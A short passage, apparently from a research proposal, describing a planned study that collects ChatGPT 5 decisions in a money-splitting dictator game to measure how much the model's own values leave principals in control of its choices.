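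To measure how much of the decision instructions leave open, researchers need a different test, one that varies the instructions and keeps the model the same. *AI as an Agent* takes this approach. It will collect 2,000 to 3,000 decisions from ChatGPT 5 by February 2027, varying both the AI's objective and what it knows about people's preferences. If the AI divides the money much more selfishly for a dictator who prefers a selfish split than for one who prefers a fair split, its own values leave the principal a good deal of control. Because the study uses a single model, it can't show how much the results would change under a different value specification. To test that, researchers would have to give the same principals' instructions to agents with different specifications and compare the splits.
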